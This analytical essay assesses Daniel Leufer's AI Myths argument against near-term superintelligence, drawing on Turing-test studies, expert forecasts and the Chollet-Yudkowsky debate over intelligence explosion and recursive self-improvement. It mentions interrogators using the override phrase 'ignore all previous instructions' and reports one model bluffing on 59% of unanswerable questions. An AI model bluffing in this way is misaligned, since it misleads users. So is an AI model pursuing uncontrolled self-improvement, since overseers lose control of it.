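# Daniel Leufer's argument that "superintelligence is coming soon" is a myth

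## The AI Myths project, the essay and its sources

*Superintelligence is coming soon* is one of eight essays on AI Myths, a website about common misconceptions about artificial intelligence (AI). Daniel Leufer, a philosopher who works on digital rights, launched the site on 29 July 2020. He titled each essay after the belief he disputes in it, and in this one he argues that people have no good reason to expect superintelligence soon. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general domains.

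Leufer holds a PhD in philosophy from KU Leuven in Belgium. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, hosted him from October 2019 to July 2020 on a fellowship run jointly by Mozilla and the Ford Foundation. He then joined Access Now's staff. His profile there, *Daniel Leufer*, now lists him as Senior Policy Analyst and Emerging Technologies Policy Lead.

In Access Now's *Can we move beyond the AI hype to defend human rights?*, Leufer traces the project to a session he joined in Tunis in 2019 at RightsCon, Access Now's conference on digital rights. The participants came from civil society, governments, companies and international institutions. They wanted to coordinate their work on AI and human rights, and found that they all spent a huge amount of time refuting misconceptions, so they listed the worst ones. A survey then let people rank the entries and add new ones, and Leufer settled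 on eight after further consultations, as he explains in AI Myths' *The project*. Besides "superintelligence is coming soon", the myths are that AI has agency, that AI means shiny humanoid robots, that the term "AI" has a clear meaning, that AI can be objective, that it can solve any problem, that we can't regulate it, and that ethics guidelines will save us.

The AI Myths team was looking for the most harmful beliefs, which were not necessarily the ones with the least evidence. Leufer wrote in the launch announcement, Mozilla Foundation's *AI Myths*, that misconceptions can "prevent us from identifying and fixing real problems with these systems". Of the eight myths, superintelligence is the only one about a technology that nobody had built.

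Besides Leufer, the site's team page lists software developer and design researcher Alexa Steinbrück, graphic designer Zuzana Liptakova, and Rachel Jang and Kathryn Mueller, then students at Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic. Jessica Fjeld arranged the clinic's part in the work. Fanny Hidvégi of Access Now guided the project throughout, and the reviewers included Agata Foryciarz, Sarah Chander and Vera Tylzanowski. The essay on superintelligence has no byline and uses "we" throughout, but Leufer accepts responsibility for any remaining faults, so it is fair to treat the argument as his.

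### AI in the middle of 2020

Most of what people called AI in 2020 was machine learning, in which developers train an algorithm to derive rules from a large set of data instead of writing the rules by hand. In a companion essay on AI Myths, *The term AI has a clear meaning*, Leufer dates the machine learning boom to 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton's team won an image classification contest. By 2020 the method had greatly improved translation, predictive text, and image and voice recognition. Machines had also beaten human champions at chess and go.

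These were all narrow AI, meaning systems for one task or a small set of tasks. They broke easily, and a slight change in the task could force developers to retrain them from scratch. By contrast, Leufer uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a machine that can complete, or learn to complete, any task a human can do. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, traces the term AGI to the early 2000s, when researchers wanted to recover the ambitions of the field's founders.

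Large language models (LLMs), the basis of today's chatbots and agents, were harder to classify. Developers train an LLM on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In 2020, LLMs wrote fluently but reasoned badly. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) had OpenAI's GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never produced eight. OpenAI described a much larger model, GPT-3, two months before AI Myths went online, but Leufer does not discuss it in the essay.

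He invited corrections and called the site a "live resource", but there is little sign that he has revised the essay. It has no revision note and refers to nothing later than 2020, and in July 2026 the latest news item on the AI Myths home page was dated 25 October 2020.

### The argument

Leufer does not number his premises. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Only narrow AI exists. Researchers have built tools for particular tasks. Some of them hope for AGI, but nobody has developed anything of the sort.
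2. The best-known forecast rests on a bad test. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts human-level AI by 2029, and his measure is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a text conversation. Engineers could design a machine that excels at this and at little else.
3. Intelligence depends on body and environment. Here Leufer follows the machine learning researcher François Chollet: more computing power will not by itself make a machine more intelligent.
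4. Self-improvement meets friction. Some writers expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and each round speeds up the next. Leufer replies, again with Chollet, that obstacles outside the machine would slow this down.
5. So progress will be gradual. Leufer expects machine learning to bring huge improvements, but by degrees.

Most of these arguments are about what intelligence is, while the title is about when superintelligence will arrive. If Chollet is right that intelligence makes sense only relative to a body and a setting, a machine with an enormous IQ would achieve little at any date, so his argument is an objection to the idea of superintelligence, whenever it is predicted to arrive. If the Turing test is a poor measure, the year 2029 loses the support Kurzweil gave it, but another forecaster could reach the same year with a better measure. The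 claim about friction is mainly about how fast progress would be after machines can already improve themselves. We can infer little from it about how long they will take to get that far.

The claim about timing therefore rests on the observation about narrow AI. Leufer writes that AGI is not anything "we actually have, or are currently close to developing". It was true in 2020 that we didn't have AGI. To show that we weren't close to developing it, he needs some account of how far narrow AI was from general AI, but he offers mostly the distinction between the two and Bostrom's reluctance to name a date. In the companion essay, he borrows a comparison from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who says that expecting progress on narrow tasks to add up to general intelligence is like thinking one can build a ladder to the moon. The comparison assumes that small steps can't close the gap, which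 is the point in dispute.

Even one of the site's makers has since described AI that does not fit the category of narrow AI. In *Talking about 'AI'*, Steinbrück (2026) describes foundation models, the large models behind many current products, as capable of many different kinds of work, and contrasts them with older, narrow systems that developers built for one clearly defined job. She calls LLMs highly sophisticated autocomplete and lists a lack of intelligence among their faults, but she does not count them as narrow. Leufer's two categories leave no place for a system that is broad but falls short of humans at some things.

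Leufer's account of narrow AI is also in some tension with his use of Chollet. He explains why existing systems are narrow by contrasting them with humans, who adapt easily when the rules change. Later he quotes with approval Chollet's view that human intelligence is itself specialised "in the problem of being human". He could reconcile the two by saying that humans are much more flexible than a chess program but not general in an absolute sense. But then Chollet's point does not count against AGI as Leufer defines it, because that definition requires only what humans can do.

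Leufer does not say that superintelligence is impossible. The researchers who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name, assumed that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Leufer calls this assumption debatable, but adds that anyone who accepts it must grant that machines could in principle surpass us. Bender (2026) is more critical, objecting that the Dartmouth group avoided having to support the assumption by labelling it a "conjecture".

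### What "myth" means here

A myth, in Leufer's sense, is a popular belief that people hold for bad reasons, and it could still turn out to be true. He writes that none of the eight myths has "a simple, straightforward refutation", and he describes the essays as clearing away obvious misconceptions and pointing to further reading. At the end of the essay on superintelligence, he concedes that speculation on the subject "cannot be definitively refuted", since technological leaps might surprise the sceptics.

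Leufer follows the concession with a joke. He writes that superintelligence may already exist and be biding its time on the stock market. He adds that we also can't rule out that aliens built one, that it overthrew them, and that this "superintelligent alien overlord" is on its way to destroy us.

The comparison puts the burden of proof on the believer. Anyone can think up a possibility that nobody can rule out, and a sceptic does not have to disprove each one. This is a fair reply to someone who argues only that superintelligence is possible. The computer scientist Cal Newport later made a similar complaint in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*. He imagines a speaker at a bioethics conference who lectures on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus without explaining why anyone will soon be able to clone one.

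Newport's version is the better of the two, because a speaker could meet his demand by explaining realistically and specifically how the thing will happen. The alien overlord version leaves no room for such an explanation. Nobody has any evidence of the aliens, whereas Leufer himself describes "remarkable progress" in narrow AI since 1956 and mentions researchers who aim at AGI. That evidence may be weak, but its strength can be debated. Someone who puts the chance of superintelligence within thirty years at one in ten is making an estimate, not asking for a refutation, and a critic has to answer with a different estimate and reasons for it. Leufer offers no estimate, so a reader cannot tell whether he thought the chance was one in five or one in a million.

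### The sources and the reading list

Leufer relies mostly on Chollet for his argument. He quotes him seven times and takes the premises about embodiment and friction from him, largely from the 2017 essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion". Within weeks of that essay, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a detailed rebuttal, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which Leufer does not address. Kurzweil is the main target, and his forecast is the only one whose basis Leufer examines. Leufer cites Bostrom and the mathematician I. J. Good, who first described an intelligence explosion, mostly for definitions.

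The reading list is more balanced than the essay. Leufer sorts it into general discussions, arguments for, arguments against, and readings on the Turing test. Among the arguments for, he recommends the philosopher David Chalmers as "philosophically rigorous" and calls a paper by K. Eric Drexler "relatively sober". This praise is hard to reconcile with the image of an alien overlord. Drexler's idea also poses a problem for the argument from narrow AI, since he pictures general intelligence as a comprehensive set of AI services, which narrow tools might supply.

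Two other items on the list support opposing views of what developers can achieve by scaling, or giving AI systems more computing power and data. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from seventy years of research that general methods that exploit computation beat methods that build in human knowledge. His examples are chess, go, speech recognition and computer vision, where search and learning on faster machines outperformed researchers' attempts to program in what people know.

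Bender and Koller propose a thought experiment called the octopus test. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages by cable. A very clever octopus taps the line, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and begins to impersonate one of the speakers. It manages small talk, but when the other speaker asks how to fend off a bear with only some sticks, it can't give useful help because it has never connected any word with a thing.

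Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, however much text it is given. If they are right, scaling up an LLM of the 2020 kind makes it a better imitator but does not teach it meaning. Sutton's history suggests betting on scale instead. Yet when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, asked him in 2025 whether LLMs bear out his lesson, Sutton hesitated. He said that LLMs use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Bender and Koller allow that a machine could learn meaning from text combined with photographs or records of interaction. So all three doubt that text alone is enough, but none rules out a machine that also learns from other sources.

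The octopus test has had a mixed record since. Bender and Koller thought that no pure language model could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". By 2025, Patel could cite models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers had trained those models further on solving problems, so the argument, read strictly, doesn't cover them. But a reader in 2020 who took the octopus test as a limit on LLM-based systems would have been badly wrong.

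Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*. They described invented languages with unusual rules to five models or model versions, without examples, so familiar word patterns often pointed to the wrong answer. They ran each model fifty times on each rule. Results varied considerably, but for every rule at least one model clearly followed the instructions, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. They infer that LLMs can form abstractions that depend on meaning, but do not claim that the models understand as people do.

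That counts against the popular idea that LLMs only manipulate surface patterns, but it does not settle the dispute with Bender and Koller, who define meaning as a link between words and something outside language. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the answer depends on how meaning is defined. Text-only models arguably lack meaning if it is reference to things in the world, but they may have some if it includes what the logician Gottlob Frege called sense, roughly the way an expression presents its object. Others reply that the structure inside a model could correspond to the structure of the world, an idea that *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses.

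Bostrom defines superintelligence as outperforming people, and a machine could do that without understanding anything in Bender and Koller's sense. So their argument bears on Leufer's question only where a lack of understanding would make the machine fail at the task, as it does when the octopus has to deal with the bear.

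## Whether human-level AI was near

Leufer's statement that nobody was close to AGI in 2020 depends on what counts as AGI, so he begins with definitions. People sometimes call a machine superintelligent if it exceeds human intelligence. In the AI Myths essay, he points out that a basic calculator meets this standard because it does arithmetic far better than any person. Dogs would also meet it if other kinds of task count, because they are better than people at catching drug smugglers.

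Bostrom had noticed the same problem, which is why his definition requires superiority across many very general domains. In his account, a machine could meet this definition by thinking much faster than we do, pooling many lesser intelligences, or thinking better. Leufer takes Bostrom to be talking about general AI, since calculators are already "a form of narrow superintelligence".

Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, discusses a conversation about AGI between the columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. The two men went through several definitions and seemed to settle on systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio objects that calculators and automated telephone switchboards would meet this definition.

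Leufer moves too quickly from Bostrom's definition to his own, though. A machine that greatly outperformed the best scientists, programmers and lawyers but could not cook a meal would arguably fit Bostrom's definition. It would fail Leufer's test for AGI, which requires the ability to do any task a human can. In 2020 no system came near either standard, so the difference hardly mattered. It matters more now because much of the progress since then has been in work that people do at a computer.

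### The AI effect

Leufer writes that most people are reluctant to treat machine victories at chess and go as proof of real intelligence. This is usually called the AI effect. People see an ability as a mark of intelligence only until a computer has it. Leufer quotes a line attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet."

He doesn't say whether people are right to react this way, and sometimes they are. Before computers beat chess champions, it was reasonable to suppose that playing at that level took wide-ranging intelligence. Fast search and a good way of scoring positions turned out to be enough, so people learned that chess required less than they had thought. But if a sceptic gives the same reply after every success, no achievement would count as evidence that general AI is getting closer.

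The AI effect complicates Leufer's own argument. He classifies everything machines have achieved as narrow AI and reserves general AI for something nobody has built. If the effect is real, we should expect people to call a new ability narrow soon after machines acquire it, whether or not the label fits.

Leufer sets the standard for human-level AI in advance as "any task that a human can do", which is the best protection against changing it as machines improve. But this standard doesn't show how close AI is to human level, since a system that could do 95% of what humans do would still fail it.

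### From narrow to general-purpose systems

Leufer describes existing AI systems as tools that are "typically useless for any other task" than the one their developers had in mind. That was accurate for a chess program or an image classifier, but already doubtful for GPT-3, which could attempt translation, trivia questions and simple sums after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without retraining. GPT-3 did many of these tasks badly, but the variety of tasks it could attempt meant it was not a narrow system.

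By late 2026 the description no longer fits the leading systems. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) lists programming, mathematics, research, tool use and coherent work over long periods among the abilities of frontier AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 models, for example, write software, and an engineer, Carter Church, used one to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours (AFP, *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, October 2026). *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes using the same family of models to design new proteins, a job that biologists usually give to specialised software.

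AI systems have also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP. Whether the two classes differ is an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP problem, and the question had been open since the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson discussed both proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

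Scores on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research institute Epoch AI, give some idea of the speed of the change. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest set of problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

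Scores have also risen on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% in the paper that introduced it in January 2025. Anthropic reported 74.2% for its Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The newer model could use tools, which may account for part of the gain. Both benchmarks consist of questions with definite answers, and answering those is very different from doing someone's job for a year.

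The models are also uneven in ways that human experts are not. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. A mathematician of comparable ability who bluffed that often would lose colleagues' trust. But the figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was only 4%, so guessing looks more like something developers can reduce than a fixed limit of LLMs. The protein work was uneven too. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, and only about 11% of the designs bound to their targets.

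So "only narrow AI exists" is no longer true, but the evidence above doesn't show that AI can do any task a human can. None of it involves plumbing or nursing, and Leufer's definition of AGI includes both. People who say that AGI has arrived generally use a less demanding definition. RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* describes how some technology commenters on X came to agree that it had arrived in the last days of 2025, after updates to Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. They took AGI to mean programs that match or exceed humans at most economically valuable tasks.

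Even people inside the AI companies have mostly not claimed that AI already surpasses humans in every area. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, wrote in comments published with it that the labs are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. His description is nearer to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence than to Leufer's definition of AGI. It is quite possible that developers will build superintelligence in Bostrom's sense before they build AGI in Leufer's.

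### Kurzweil's forecast and the Turing test

Leufer's main example of a bad forecast is Kurzweil's for 2029, the year Kurzweil expects an AI to "pass a valid Turing test". In the version of the test Leufer describes, a tester exchanges text messages with a human and a machine, and both try to convince the tester that they are human.

Leufer considers this test a poor measure of intelligence and calls inferring human-level intelligence from a pass "nonsense". If a machine passed, he argues, it would most likely be because somebody had designed it to excel at one narrow task, which is "essentially about deceiving a tester".

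Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran an approximate test of both claims. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a human and an AI system at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was the human. They analysed 1,023 of these games.

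They tested three LLMs and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. All the LLMs received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 also received a persona, with instructions to act like an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture, keep most replies under five words, leave off full stops and not pretend to know much about the world.

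The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI as the human. If they could not tell the difference, the figure would be about 50%.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
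| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona did better than the real people it competed against. Interrogators in the undergraduate group could reliably pick out both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 when the models were not given the persona.

The results support Leufer's view that the test is weak. GPT-4o can write working programs and ELIZA mostly turns the user's statements into questions, yet interrogators mistook them for humans about equally often. A measure of intelligence should not give the two similar scores. Interrogators also judged GPT-4.5 to be human 37 percentage points more often when it was told to adopt a persona that sounded less knowledgeable. Some interrogators who correctly identified the human said they did so because the person didn't know something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems, and only indirectly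 how intelligent it is.

The transcripts also show a trace of the AI effect. Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess and arithmetic, but the actual interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of the games and made small talk in 61%. Jones and Bergen suggest that people may no longer see logic and calculation as distinctively human, because computers have become so good at them.

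Leufer's other claim held up badly. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 are general-purpose models that nobody built to win the imitation game, and a page of instructions was enough to make them imitate teenagers convincingly. The researchers did tailor the prompt to the task, and a defender of Leufer could object that they tried five prompts and seven LLMs in a preliminary study and kept the best performers. But the same model could summarise a contract if given a different prompt, whereas the brittle systems Leufer had in mind needed retraining after a small change in the rules. Jones and Bergen similarly write that the ease of prompting is arguably what makes LLMs so flexible.

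None of this settles Kurzweil's forecast, because he wants a harder test. The entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor has bet him that no machine will pass by 2029, and under their rules each judge interviews every candidate for two hours. Interrogators in the 2025 study had five minutes, and most of them spent it on small talk. Those who said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions were the most accurate, so a patient judge who knew these tricks would have done better. Kurzweil may still win the bet, but even then Leufer would be right that passing the test does not show human-level intelligence.

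### Bostrom's dates and other experts' forecasts

Leufer contrasts Kurzweil with Bostrom, who "refuses to give a concrete date". Leufer adds that the paths to superintelligence in Bostrom's 2014 book "all require incredible technological advances such as whole brain emulation", which means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a copy of it on a computer.

This is a misleading summary of the book. Emulation is one of five paths that Bostrom considers. The others are AI, biological enhancement of human brains, links between brains and computers, and better networks of people. Bostrom directly compares emulation with the AI path, which does not involve copying a brain. He thought emulation was unlikely in the near future because it needed several technologies that did not exist. He thought somebody could in principle write a self-improving AI on an ordinary personal computer, although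 it was unlikely that anyone would soon work out how. Leufer is right that the AI path would also take a large advance. But he chose the example with the most visible obstacles, and developers have since made their progress on the AI path.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts when machines would reach a high level of general ability. The median answer was an even chance by around 2040 to 2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) mentions that Bostrom cites this result in his book. A short version of the poll appeared in 2014, so Leufer could have used it. It would have helped him against Kurzweil, since most of the experts expected a later date than 2029, but it would also have made "myth" harder to defend, because experts as well as science fiction fans took seriously an even chance within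 twenty or thirty years.

Later forecasts shifted toward earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date by which AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving went from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) describes a larger shift on the forecasting website Metaculus, where the median date for the first general AI system fell from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

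The surveys are hard to interpret because the answers depend so much on the question. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave dates decades later when asked about the full automation of jobs. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives two more figures from that survey that are hard to reconcile. The median researcher saw a 25% chance by the early 2030s that AI would do every task better or more cheaply than humans, but only a 5% chance by 2033 that AI could do the job of an AI researcher, even though "every task" includes that job.

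In early 2025 sceptics could point to a survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Salvaggio cites this as a reason to doubt that AGI is imminent. But the finding concerns only current approaches, so a researcher could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI within ten years from some new technique.

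The most recent large survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition excludes narrow tools such as calculators. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date was 2050 among experts, with a 25% chance by 2039, and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction.

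The 2050 estimate is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so the overall chance by that year is closer to 40% than to 50%. The question was also about when the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the AI effect could easily delay agreement. After both adjustments, the expert median is not much earlier than in Müller and Bostrom's poll, even though AI has changed greatly since then. Judging by the experts' estimates, Leufer's "not close" was reasonable in 2020, and many of them would say the same today.

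Those numbers may not be reliable, because experts have recently expected AI to progress more slowly than it has. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median expert on the same panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at only 30%. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of these problems, followed in November 2026.

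An expert forecast in the 2026 survey also began to look too low before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task, measured in a human expert's working time, AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best figure at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, the evaluator METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

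Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of forecasts against the previous eighteen months and found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's results are a reason to put some weight on earlier dates for human-level AI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 among participants in a 2025 forecasting exercise. As a group they were about right on benchmarks that year, although people who sign up for such an exercise probably lean towards early dates. Todd's results don't show that 2050 is too late for AGI, because people can misjudge the next benchmark and still be right that the last few human abilities will take decades.

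In one of the shortest forecasts, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of that year. Twelve days later, Tadepalli (2026) replied in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that their new evidence is about automating AI research. He points out that people who expect superintelligence to take decades mostly dispute the next step, from automated AI research to machines that outdo experts in every other field.

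## Whether AI can rapidly improve itself

The step that Tadepalli singles out, from automated AI research to machines that surpass people at everything, has been in dispute since the 1960s. I. J. Good gave the classic argument for it. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

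In the AI Myths essay, Leufer dates Good's paper to 1963, probably the date of a draft. Eth and Davidson (2025) give 1965 in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, and the philosopher David Thorstad cites it as 1966. Good thought somebody would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, so forecasts of this kind have failed before.

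"Unquestionably" was too strong, because the argument shows that the machine could make a better machine, but not how much better or how long that would take. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could slow even with no humans involved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore distinguishes full automation of AI research from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. Writers on the subject often treat the two as the same.

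Kurzweil predicts a "Singularity" in 2045, a point at which technological growth brings some irreversible and revolutionary change. Unlike Good, who expects machines to surpass people, Kurzweil expects people to merge with the AI they have created and "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold." If this increase began with human-level AI in 2029, it would take thirty doublings in sixteen years, or about one every six months. Leufer answers both men with an argument from Chollet.

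### Chollet's case against an explosion

Chollet argues that intelligence exists only relative to a problem and an environment. He imagines a human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. It has more computing power than the octopus's own, but it is built for hands that grab and eyes on a moving head, and he doubts it would survive more than a few days. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems.

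Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who wrote MIRI's reply to Chollet, accepts the theorem but denies that it matters. The theorem covers "all possible problems", including those in worlds where the past is no guide to the future. Our world has patterns, so some methods work in many more settings than others.

Yudkowsky uses coins to illustrate that generality is a matter of degree. One program always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is ideal for one bent coin and bad for most others. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of heads on the next flip at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. Its estimate starts at one half and reaches about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails, and it can learn the bias of any coin in a few hundred flips. A person can also notice that a coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, a pattern the second program can't detect.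 Each of the three can handle more than the one before, but none is fully general, and there is no reason to think humans are as general as a mind can be.

As for the octopus, Yudkowsky asks why it would matter if an AI needed three days to learn to use the body. Any mind needs some experience of a new setting, but it may not need much. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself go in three days by playing against itself, and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. Go is a favourable case, though, because a program can play millions of games on a computer, and nobody can practise running a hospital that way. AI research is somewhere in between. Much of it is writing code and running experiments on computers, but the experiments can be slow and expensive.

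Chollet also argues from very clever people. If intelligence by itself gave people power over their circumstances, those with exceptional IQs would have exceptional power, and they don't. Leufer extends this to a machine with an IQ of 3,000, which he thinks could not realise its potential in the world as it is. (The number means little, since IQ scores rank people against other people.)

Yudkowsky replies that humans are all very similar compared with the range of possible minds. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than anyone else's, or ten thousand times faster. He also could not have had much mental machinery that other people lack. If a new ability needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, only about one person in a thousand has all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the combination. Complex abilities therefore end up in nearly everyone,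 and a genius has the same basic design as the rest of us. Yudkowsky argues that Chollet's reasoning would also allow someone to survey the cleverest chimpanzees and conclude that no human would ever walk on the Moon.

If differences among humans are weak evidence about minds far outside the human range, the inference from geniuses to machines fails, but it doesn't follow that such minds would be powerful. The chimpanzee comparison is some evidence that they would be, but it is a single case, and Chollet could reply that people reached the Moon thanks to thousands of years of accumulated culture. Leufer argues separately that inequality and the climate crisis persist for reasons other than a lack of brainpower. He is probably right, but an intelligence explosion requires machines to get better at designing machines, not to solve inequality.

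Chollet answers that the ability to design AI lies mostly in shared tools such as books, computers and mathematics. He concludes that civilisation has been in a self-improving loop for a long time, and that better brains would not fundamentally change it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) partly supports this view, describing weak loops of self-improvement, with people still involved, as arguably already under way. But Chollet goes further, saying that our brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process".

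Yudkowsky finds this startling. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. They would spend a lot of time waiting for their computers, so he expects progress would be perhaps fifty times faster. If Chollet were right, progress would hardly be faster at all.

Chollet's last argument is that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks, and he thinks the result is usually linear progress. His main example is science. He says physics advanced no more between 1950 and 2000 than in the fifty years before. Yudkowsky points to the world economy, which has kept growing exponentially because people find ways around bottlenecks. He broadly accepts that recent science has not sped up, but blames human bureaucracy. Science and the economy have both depended on human labour, which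 grows slowly, so neither is strong evidence about Good's argument, which concerns what happens when machines supply the labour.

Chollet's emphasis has changed since 2017, when he wrote that all the intelligent systems we know are highly specialised. He later created ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that tests fluid intelligence, roughly the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. In a 2025 comment quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he says that a system that fails this very basic test has almost no ability to adapt, and that passing shows a "non-zero" amount. Because a machine can score higher or lower on such a test, it is harder to dismiss general intelligence as a misleading idea, as Leufer does on Chollet's authority.

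### How strong friction has to be

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that there is some friction, but the key question is whether there is enough to stop progress from accelerating. Eth and Davidson reduce this to one number, r, which is how many times the quality of AI software doubles each time the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. A low r means improvements quickly become harder to find.

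Suppose AI systems do all the research, at a rate proportional to the quality of their software. Each doubling of quality takes 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, so it multiplies the total effort required by 2^(1/r). Each doubling then needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the software is also twice as good, so it does the same work in half the time, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

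The table shows the result if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Length of each doubling, in months | Time to a 32-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 2.8 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 31 years |

When r is 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 41 months. That can't happen, so r would have to fall at some point as the software approached physical limits. When r is 0.5, software quality rises by the same amount every year, which is the linear progress Chollet describes. In this model, his view is that r is about 0.5, and Good's is that r is greater than 1. We would have to measure r to find out which of them is right, because reasoning about the nature of intelligence can't settle it.

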